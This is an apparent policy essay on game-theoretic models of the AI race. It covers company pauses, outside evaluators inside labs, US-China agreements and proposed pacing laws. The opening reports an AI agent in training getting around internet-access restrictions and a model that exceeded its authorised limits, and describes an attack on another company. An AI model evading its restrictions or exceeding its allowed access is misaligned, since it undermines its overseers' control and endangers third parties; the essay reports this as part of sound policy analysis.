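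OpenAI went further in late September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits.

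These actions were sacrifices, and OpenAI's condition for resuming concerned its own safeguards rather than its rivals' behaviour. They refute the claim that a developer does best to keep going at full speed whatever the danger. They are much weaker evidence against the RAND and Tan models, in which nobody stops alone, because those models assume that everyone shares the harm, whereas an agent that breaks into another company mainly endangers its victim and its maker.

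Such incidents can be expensive for the company itself. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Suppose a company thinks another incident would cost it 20 times as much as a two-week delay. It should then pause if doing so lowers the chance of an incident by more than 5 percentage points, whether or not its rivals pause too, which makes this kind of danger close to a harmony game for the company.

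The August pauses were also too short to force anyone to choose between safety and staying ahead, since a developer with a three-month lead keeps most of it after stopping for two weeks. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a bigger sacrifice for OpenAI, but customers have their own reasons to avoid a model that exceeds its instructions. None of these pauses clearly tested the pessimistic prediction, because that would require a developer to stop for long enough to lose its lead over a danger that fell mostly on other people.

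### A call to slow down together

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower improvement of the most capable models. ANI, an Indian news agency, summarised its three steps in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026): outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and countries would cooperate globally. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step regardless of what others did.

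Martin notes that leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. Altman pledged to match the commitment on evaluators, and xAI's Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". But Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Two months later, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in an essay that people would keep control of superintelligence only if researchers departed from the "default path".

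This agreement is weak evidence that the companies are in a stag hunt, because players in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a joint slowdown, and nobody had yet asked any company to slow down. Altman's promise was more informative because it concerned a specific action that outsiders could check.

Martin also explains why the companies talk about pacing rather than a pause. He sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if someone can invent a technology, someone eventually will. On this view, an indefinite halt is impractical, and companies can at most slow development enough to get safeguards ready in time. The time this gains depends on how soon outsiders could catch up.

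Companies can also ask a government for rules that bind all of them. In June, Amodei released an essay together with Anthropic's legislative proposal on testing frontier models, and wrote that AI requires "collective action". If Congress passed such a law, American developers would not have to trust each other to run the tests voluntarily. Lobbying for binding rules is better evidence of sincerity than endorsing an essay, because the company may have to follow those rules. But a company that already does most of the required testing would have to spend less to comply than its competitors.

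President Trump has shown little interest in becoming that enforcer. VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence". He told Fox News in November that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". That same month, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

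What the White House did arrange was voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on super intelligence. Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police", with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It brought in Meta, which had resisted a joint slowdown, and Nvidia, which sells chips to the others. Barrett's model predicts this combination of wide membership and light duties. Companies that would refuse to slow down can sign a promise to let auditors in. (Competitors that agreed on their speed of development might also face the charge of forming a cartel, a question for the discussion of policy below.)

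### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Altman and Amodei's pledges on evaluators are the part of September's debate that outsiders can check against later conduct. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, welcomed the pledges as a good first step in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It added that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers ignored the evaluators' findings.

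Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun work with "employee-like access". OpenAI named its four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Both companies acted within about two months of the pledges, but on different terms.

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams |
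| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Limited access; needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six staff for four months, with restricted access |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
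| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible. It can't veto METR's findings, though it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Customers' data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models remain off limits to METR.

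OpenAI's terms are tighter. Altman had promised "employee-like access" too, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators and that the industry has no standards yet for such work.

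Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential. The right has some value even to readers who never see the evidence, because many acknowledged gaps in a report are a warning to them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise sets out the conditions its staff will work under.

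Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI with inviting in credible critics but concludes that it has not met Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI didn't mention the pledge and presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which he thinks it plausibly does. If so, the accord set an easier standard than the pledge OpenAI's chief executive had made 17 days earlier. A minimum that everyone accepts can improve the least willing company's conduct and still let a more willing one do less than it promised.

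The episode is mixed evidence about the game. OpenAI followed Anthropic's example, which a company determined to race might not have done if it didn't need to please the public, but it did less than Anthropic despite having the chance to match it. Political pressure may explain the whole programme. Letting evaluators in also doesn't oblige a company to slow down, so even full compliance wouldn't show that either company would slow down if its rival did.

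The evaluators might still make a slowdown easier. Fudenberg and Koh suggested that METR staff inside a company could let rivals see progress the company would otherwise hide. Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months on what its models can do, including unreleased models that pose significant extra risks. Reports this frequent could be enough in the earlier example with a 12 per cent yearly hazard, where two firms could sustain pacing if each saw the other's progress within eight months. But companies withhold details of training and computing power, and METR's assessment of one training run at OpenAI may show whether a model misbehaves without showing how far ahead the model is.

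The reports could also help with Anthropic's promise to match competitors that have strong protections. The promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about their safety, and a favourable report by an independent evaluator would be much better evidence than a competitor's press release. An unfavourable report would give Anthropic grounds for not delaying. Anthropic needs this evidence for every competitor with a highly capable model, so favourable reports on OpenAI alone wouldn't be enough.

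### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to give up less than the companies have. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both capitals, except that only the Chinese one still calls the technology AI.

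The US-China incident channel and "super intelligence" dialogue don't limit what anyone can build. It isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, quickly ruled out anything more ambitious, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

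Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described the dialogue's aims before a further summit in the Chinese city of Shenzhen. According to Mint, he said the talks should prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a hotline for reporting serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Each government would benefit from these measures even if it meant to win the race. For example, a hotline can stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, without slowing either side's AI development.

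Even Root's very hostile model allows this sort of cooperation, since some risks threaten both countries. The cooperation therefore doesn't show whether they face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma over the pace of development. But it is evidence against the broader claim, which people sometimes infer from the race, that the two countries can't agree on anything about AI.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This goal is broader and vaguer than the one Bessent described. VOA reports that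 no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Because the understanding was only spoken and the two sides describe it differently, each can decide later what it promised.

Bessent separated the agreement from the AI race. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he said the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead", and that the rule on military operations had "nothing to do with competition". Trump announced "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations. He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

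If Trump believes that, and also believes the technology is "almost completely good", as he said in Shenzhen, he is describing a contest with a large winner's advantage and a low risk of catastrophe. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two evenly matched states with those beliefs would both race, and might even be in deadlock. Politicians' remarks to reporters are poor evidence of their private beliefs, but the administration's actions suggest the same beliefs. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the summit. The new rules also cover chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad.

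Bessent added that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. Roussel and colleagues expect a state with a large and secure lead to pause, but the US government treats its lead as a reason to continue. It may doubt that the lead is secure, or it may think an AI catastrophe is too unlikely, or not bad enough, to justify giving up any of that lead. The model doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but they call for different remedies. Better intelligence about China would address the doubt about the lead, while only better evidence about the technology could change the government's estimate of the danger.

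Each side has a reason to break even the understanding on military AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army hopes to use AI to decide and act faster than its enemies. The American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. If keeping a person in charge slows an army down, each side does better in a war by cheating, whatever the other does. Cheating would also be very hard to detect. Liao fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations, and an inspector who saw a human signature on every order still wouldn't know whether a person or the machine had made the decision.

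## What does the game framing leave out, and can it do harm?

In one week of November 2026, the US government tightened its chip controls on China and announced "joint guardrails" with it. In most of the models above, both steps would be actions by one player that ranks the possible outcomes and acts on that ranking. The players, their options and their payoffs also stay fixed, and everyone chooses rationally. Nobody takes these simplifications literally, but they matter only if they change the answer, so critics have to show where they do.

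### A government with three factions

A group may have no consistent ranking of its options even when each of its members does. Suppose three equally powerful factions in a government are choosing between racing, a treaty with the rival, and stricter rules at home.

| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security officials | Race | Treaty | Rules at home |
| Internationalists | Treaty | Rules at home | Race |
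| Nationalists who fear AI | Rules at home | Race | Treaty |

If a government has three factions, two may prefer racing over a treaty, two a treaty over domestic rules, and two domestic rules over racing. Whatever the government does, a majority would then prefer something else, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. The government's policy depends on which options come up for a decision and in what order, and no payoff table can represent its preferences.

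A strong leader can impose a ranking, but a leader who makes a deal abroad usually also needs consent at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). Leaders bargain with each other and with their own legislators, ministries, companies and voters at the same time. A leader's "win-set", in Putnam's term, is the set of agreements that the leader could get approved at home. Two leaders can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

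Suppose officials in Beijing won't open their data centres to inspectors for a pause shorter than four months, and Congress won't accept a pause longer than six. The two presidents can agree on any length from four to six months. If an election then lowers Congress's limit to three months, no deal is possible, even if both presidents still want one and neither country trusts the other any less. An analyst who treated each government as a single player might mistake this for a prisoner's dilemma.

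A small win-set can also help a leader in bargaining. If Beijing asked for a year, the American president could truthfully reply that Congress would never pass it. Leaders therefore have a reason to exaggerate the opposition they face at home. Putnam also distinguished between leaders who break a promise because it suits them and leaders who can't get a sincere promise ratified. A rival may not be able to tell which has happened, so under the grim trigger described earlier, a single lost Senate vote could start a permanent race.

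What a government says to its own voters can shrink the other side's win-set. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a meeting in Shanghai just after the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it describes the kind of effect Putnam had in mind.

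Modellers can reply that a two-level game is still a game, and political scientists have since written formal versions of it. But to apply one, an analyst needs to know what Congress, the Chinese security services and the largest companies would each accept, which is much harder to find out than what a president says he wants.

### Winners and losers at home

Aklin and Mildenberger (2018), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, go further than Putnam and argue that conflict inside countries may explain most of what governments do about climate change. They reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with officials, and found surprisingly weak evidence for the usual scholarly view that climate change is a free-riding problem, in which each country waits for the others to cut emissions. Governments adopted climate policies whether or not other countries did, and with or without a treaty to stop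 free-riding. In their view, the fight in each country between those who would lose from a climate policy, such as coal companies, and those who would gain mattered more.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, reply that these findings aren't evidence against free-riding, because the standard models never implied that countries would copy each other or do nothing without a treaty. Suppose two countries each gain 1 from every unit of emissions that either of them cuts, and cutting x units costs a country x²/2. A selfish country will cut one unit, because cutting any more would cost it more than it gains. It will do this without a treaty and whatever the other country does. Each country then has a net gain of 1.5, but would have had 2 if both had cut two units. Free-riding leaves both countries worse off here, even though both cut emissions and neither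 responds to the other.

Aklin and Mildenberger maintained their position in a response whose title refers to *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding*. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, offers a way to reconcile the two sides. He finds that countries' climate efforts rise together over time. In the model he uses to explain this, countries still have an incentive to free-ride, but they also learn from each other's policies whether a green transition pays and whether it can succeed politically.

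AI policy in Washington looks at least partly like Aklin and Mildenberger's account of climate. According to Transformer, the Biden administration restricted China's access to chips to win the race, while President Trump's advisers argued for winning it by selling American technology as widely as possible. Nvidia, which sells chips, called the export controls "misguided", while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wanted them tighter. Changes in who influenced the White House seem to explain the reversal better than anything in China's conduct. But the Trump administration then tightened the controls in November 2026, so the influence of any one industry has limits.

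Rivals may also matter more in AI than in climate, because a country that stops developing AI alone may think it is risking defeat in a war, while one that cuts its emissions alone loses some money. No government has yet paused frontier AI, so nobody can test whether restraint depends on what rivals do, as Aklin and Mildenberger did for climate.

The two explanations are hard to separate in practice, because people use fear of the rival to win political fights at home. In 2024, California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models before their release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". An argument like that can defeat a bill even if the bill would not have helped China.

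### Players, options and prizes that change

A model of the AI race written in 2017 would probably have left out OpenAI, then a small laboratory that later came to lead the race. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts how Google published the transformer architecture that year and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Existing players also try to decide who else can play. *The Great AI Game*, a report from the Austrian research institute oiip, describes how the states and firms that control AI's infrastructure use it to protect their advantage and shut competitors out.

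Some modellers make the same complaint. Han and colleagues point out that models of mixed human and AI societies usually treat artificial agents as independent, although agents owned by one company may act together. The models also leave out how the rules change while everyone adapts to them. Han and colleagues propose models with several levels, in which agents interact within and between organisations. Such models would be more realistic, but modellers would have to guess many more parameter values.

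The choice between racing and restraint leaves out even more. RAND has described the competition over AI as a pentathlon in which countries compete to develop AGI, gain military power from AI, use AI throughout the economy, dominate the global AI industry and manage AI's largest risks. A country could slow down on AGI while speeding up in the other four.

Grace considers an option missing from most of the tables above, working on safety for everyone's benefit while the rival races. In one of her examples, an AI built without any safety work has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into speed. If you do the same, you each have an even chance of finishing first. If you put everything into safety, the rival is certain to win, but half of your safety work carries over to its system. You also think the rival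 has a 5 per cent chance of wasting a success that you would have used well.

Grace finds that you should still choose safety. If the best future counts as 1, all the bad ones count as 0, and half the safety work removes half the risk, then racing is worth about 0.84 and safety about 0.88. Choosing safety gives up a 50 per cent chance of winning, but your victory would have been only slightly better than the rival's, and an unsafe system is dangerous whoever builds it. Safety remains the better choice as long as more than about 16 per cent of your work carries over to the rival. If the rival ignored your research, you would do better to race.

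The value of winning isn't fixed either. Arbel and Tokson, who are law professors, argue that the AI race has no finish line and that knowledge about AI leaks. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. But the release showed that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up may speed up its competitors too.

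This is right, but it doesn't make racing pointless. Suppose a leader advances by 10 units a year, while a follower advances by 6 on its own and gains half the current gap each year by copying. The gap settles at 8 units, where copying adds 4 units a year and both sides advance by 10. If the leader doubles its speed to 20, the gap grows to 28, but the follower ends up advancing by 20 units a year too. A government that cares only about being ahead has still gained by racing, but one that fears what the follower might do with very powerful AI has brought that danger closer.

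Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips, which depend heavily on factories and unwritten skills. They doubt that self-improving AI would produce a lasting lead, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. If they are wrong, reaching self-improving AI first would be something like crossing a finish line.

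A model can include players who don't know the payoffs. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, for example, states learn as they go. But the modeller still has to list what the players might learn, and o1 was surprising partly because few people outside OpenAI knew how well its method would work.

### When everyone is running

Companies and governments say they are racing, and they are moving fast. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, warns against concluding from this that their incentives make it a race. If chess champions are playing hard but all the prizes are for checkers, then in an important sense it isn't a chess tournament. She compares AI developers to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies get one. The horses might be full of treasure or full of soldiers, and seeing other cities pull theirs in doesn't settle which.

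Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, which works only if people choose well. If a company is racing by mistake, an analyst who infers its payoffs from its conduct will treat the mistake as a strategy and conclude that racing serves the company's interests. Optimists can make the same error if a company pauses for bad reasons.

Payoff tables can also mislead because only the order of the payoffs counts, so a player who gains 0.01 by racing is as certain to race as one who gains 100. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI make this error more generally, treating any nonzero force as irresistible. Real people often ignore small incentives because of habit, law, conscience or distraction.

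A standard way to allow for this is a logit model, in which the chance that a player picks an option rises smoothly with how much better it is. With a typical setting, a player who gains 0.1 by racing does so 52 per cent of the time, and one who gains 3 does so 95 per cent of the time. Because the size of the incentive affects the prediction, anyone using the model has to measure it.

### When a model turns into a metaphor

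Elinor Ostrom, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, gave the best-known warning about this in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She argued that models like the prisoner's dilemma become dangerous when people use them as metaphors for a real problem and base policy on them. The analyst holds certain constraints fixed to get an answer, and readers then assume that only an outside authority could change those constraints in reality. But unlike the two prisoners, whom the police hold in separate cells, people who share a fishery or a pasture can change their situation by talking to each other and making rules.

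Her examples include the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, who in the 1970s were fighting over the best spots. Over about ten years of trial and error, they worked out a system. Each September they listed the fishing spots, spaced so that no net blocked another, and drew lots for them. Every day each fisher moved one spot along, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. Enforcement was easy because if a fisher took somebody else's good spot, its rightful user would turn up to claim it.

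Ostrom also showed that an outside authority could fail in the game that seemed to require one. Two herders share a meadow. Each gets 10 if both limit their herds and 0 if neither does. If only one does, the cheat gets 11 and the other loses 1. An official who fined every cheat 2, and nobody else, would solve the problem. But suppose the official catches only 70 per cent of cheats and wrongly fines honest herders 30 per cent of the time. Against an honest neighbour, an honest herder now gets 9.4 on average and a cheat gets 9.6, so both herders again have a reason to cheat. If the official is equally accurate with cheats and honest herders, the fine works only when the official is right more than three-quarters of the time. The herders know much more about each other's animals than a distant official does, and might do better to hire a referee and share the cost.

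Unlike the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma, the heads of the AI companies can phone each other, admit outside evaluators and ask for laws, and in 2026 they did all three. An analyst who starts from the prisoner's dilemma will tend to see only two ways out, establishing a world authority or winning.

But Ostrom also studied fisheries where nobody had managed to agree on rules, and she did not claim that people who share a problem will solve it. Alanya had around a hundred fishers who worked within sight of each other, and they could spend ten years making mistakes and correcting them. An AI company can't see its rival's training runs, and a mistake with a sufficiently powerful system might be impossible to correct.

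### Who tells the race story

People have worried about calling AI development a race for nearly as long as there has been one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of race rhetoric from the risks of an actual race. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely, and they looked for other ways to describe AI that would encourage collaboration.

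Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 with *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which attacks the story that the US and China are racing to AGI. Transformer's article, by one of his co-authors, sets out much of the evidence. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, aims to spread AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing also hasn't pooled the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require.

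This is good evidence that Beijing has not publicly made AGI a national goal, but weaker evidence that there is no race. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and a government would be unlikely to announce a secret military project in a five-year plan. China could also develop very dangerous systems while aiming only at economic growth.

The article is more persuasive about who benefits from the story. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang's company at the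 time, Scale AI, had defence contracts. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the arms race helps AI firms appear too strategically important to be allowed to fail.

The profits to be made from this story are a reason to ask for evidence, but it could still be true, and Transformer accepts that some people who tell it sincerely believe it.

Grace thinks people are also drawn to the story because, in her experience, the idea of a race is "stickier" than the alternatives. She says people reduce the confusing interests of billions of strangers to an "us" and a "them", and it feels like realism to them when they start to expect the enemy to believe false things simply because those beliefs would make it race harder.

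She also objects to the word "we" in the claim that if "we" slow down, the other side will win. It usually means the United States, or people worried about AI safety. But if the United States really would slow down were it not for China, then China could propose a joint slowdown and expect the United States to agree. Someone advising only Washington would miss this option. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* argues that advocates of a national AI project ask how the United States could make American values dominate the future, and either assume those values are better than other people's or don't ask what would be good for anyone else.

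### How a false prediction can come true

Carlsmith notes that in a stag hunt, a prediction that the other side will defect can be self-fulfilling. In Grace's game with a 50 per cent chance of doom, a government should hold back only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will. Suppose Washington and Beijing would both like to hold back, and each sees a 10 per cent chance that the other is determined to race. Each can then be as much as 90 per cent sure that the other will hold back, which is enough for both to do so.

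Now suppose a publicity campaign falsely persuades Washington that the chance is 25 per cent. Washington can be at most 75 per cent sure that Beijing will hold back, so it builds. Beijing's view of American intentions hasn't changed, but it can see that Washington is about to build, so it builds too. Both build even though only Washington believed the false claim, and each now has what looks like proof that the other was always going to race.

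Arbel and Tokson describe a slower version, which scholars of international relations call a security dilemma. One country invests in AI to protect itself, a rival sees this as a threat and invests more, and each round of spending is further evidence of a race.

None of this would happen in a true prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would race whatever anyone said. So someone convinced that AI is a prisoner's dilemma can consistently think that talk of a race is harmless, or even useful, but someone who thinks it might be a stag hunt has to be more careful about such talk.

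Talk can also change the payoffs. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final table, joint restraint is worth 5 and racing alone is worth 4. If a leader has promised voters victory and would suffer political damage of 1.5 for holding back, joint restraint is worth only 3.5 to that leader, less than racing alone. The stag hunt has then become a prisoner's dilemma without any action by the rival.

The 80 per cent threshold also depends on the assumption that Washington's choice won't affect Beijing's. Suppose Beijing can see what Washington does before making its own choice. If Washington builds, Beijing will build too, and Washington gets −6. If Washington holds back, it gets 0 if Beijing also holds back and −10 if Beijing is determined to race. Washington should then hold back if it is more than 40 per cent sure that Beijing will do the same. An adviser who treats Beijing's choice as already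 made therefore asks for twice as much confidence as Washington needs, at least when neither side can hide what it's doing.

### The missile gap

The false alarm over the missile gap shows how long such a belief can last. In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later, but it turned out to have only four.

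Many people had a reason to keep the belief alive. Khrushchev wanted to look strong. The US Air Force, which would control many of the new American missiles, gave higher estimates of the Soviet force than the Army and the Navy did. John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential election. President Eisenhower doubted the gap, partly because American spy planes hadn't found the missiles, but he was reluctant to reveal what the planes had seen.

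Satellite photographs settled the question in 1961, but that wasn't enough to stop the American programme, which went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By about 1970, the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in intercontinental missiles. Historians give several reasons for the Soviet build-up, including the humiliation of the Cuban missile crisis, so the false alarm alone does not explain the real race that followed.

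A false belief about a rival's AI would probably be harder to correct than one about its missiles. Satellites could count missile silos and can find data centres, but they can't show how good an unreleased model is. However, American and Chinese companies release many of their models, so each side knows a good deal more about the other's technology than the US government knew about Soviet missiles in 1958.

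### What the critics get wrong

People can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss justified suspicion of a rival as dangerous rhetoric. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme.

The competition over AI is also real. Arbel and Tokson themselves cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy what its models could do. A government that refused to talk about rivalry would struggle to protect its companies from such copying, or to notice when a partner was cheating on an agreement. Restraint can also create security risks. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) includes opposing views on whether the greatest danger comes from the race or from the uncertain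 period before AGI arrives. If the uncertain period is the greater danger, a slowdown would prolong it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaint is mostly about facts, not game theory. If Washington has misread Beijing's plans, that is an error whether or not anyone uses game theory, and the slogans Transformer quotes don't specify any payoffs. Ostrom's worry applies more to the phrase "prisoner's dilemma", which people often use without checking whether a player would still race if its rival stopped.

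But the people who did check used models. Grace wrote down the payoffs and changed one number. Katzke and Futerman argued against the racers from their own assumptions, which would have been much harder with rival slogans. Kennard and Schnakenberg likewise objected that people had credited a theory with predictions it doesn't make. Stafford and colleagues found that the danger can fall when a laggard catches up, which few people would have guessed from the word "race".

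The remedy for a bad model is a better one, but some of the harm might come from modelling itself, even if every number is right. In the experiments described earlier, language models nearly always defected when they saw only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, without the story around them. The payoffs were correct but left out any details of the story that might have made a player hesitate, and an official who sees only the table could miss those details too.

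## Which policies follow from which game?

A player in a prisoner's dilemma gains by racing even when it knows its rival has stopped, so better information about the rival won't change its choice. In a stag hunt, that information may be all the players need to stop racing. Each of the five games described above therefore calls for a different policy.

| Game | Obstacle to restraint | Remedy | Proposal for AI |
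|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each player gains by racing even if the others stop | Penalties, or a law that binds everyone | A federal law covering every frontier developer |
| Stag hunt | Each player fears being the only one to stop | Assurance and verification | Evaluators inside companies; pledges that take effect together |
| Harmony | Players underrate a danger that would make them stop | Better information about the risk | Mandatory testing and public risk reports |
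| Deadlock | Players would rather race together than stop together | Evidence that changes their beliefs, or liability that changes their payoffs | A legal duty of care for AI companies |
| Chicken | Each player waits for the other to yield | Credible commitments and crisis channels | Red lines; the US-China incident channel |

The World Journal editorial discussed earlier also suggests different remedies for different problems. It describes a ban on using AI to make biological and chemical weapons as the widest consensus in the field, and suggests a tacit understanding could be enough there. It says a written agreement to slow AI development would first need minimal trust, which the two governments could build with hotlines and prompt notice of serious incidents.

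### One law for every developer

In the earlier example with ten developers, a developer whose nine rivals hold back gets 9 by racing and 7 by holding back too. A fine of more than 2 on every racer removes the incentive to race alone. If regulators catch only half of the racers, the fine has to be more than 4.

That is enough to sustain restraint but may not be enough to start it, because a developer that holds back alone loses 6.5. An expected penalty between 2 and 6.5 creates only a stag hunt, while a larger one creates harmony, as with the charge on racers.

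Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about treaties, because governments exist partly to solve coordination problems that private parties can't. He thinks a company that might kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. The company could not legally proceed until a neutral third party certified that it met clear standards.

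The bills before Congress would require less. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It addresses risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). These duties apply equally to every large developer, but they don't make racing less profitable. A Senate draft would go further by imposing a duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

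A rule can also limit speed directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a developer could use a much more capable model to improve future ones. A company that obeyed would be delayed but would not fall behind its American competitors.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate how much time the rule would gain. If it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept to it throughout. Delaying a training run by six weeks while research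 continued would gain only two or three days. These are medians of very wide distributions, but they suggest that a rule about how companies use their models matters more than a pause in one kind of training.

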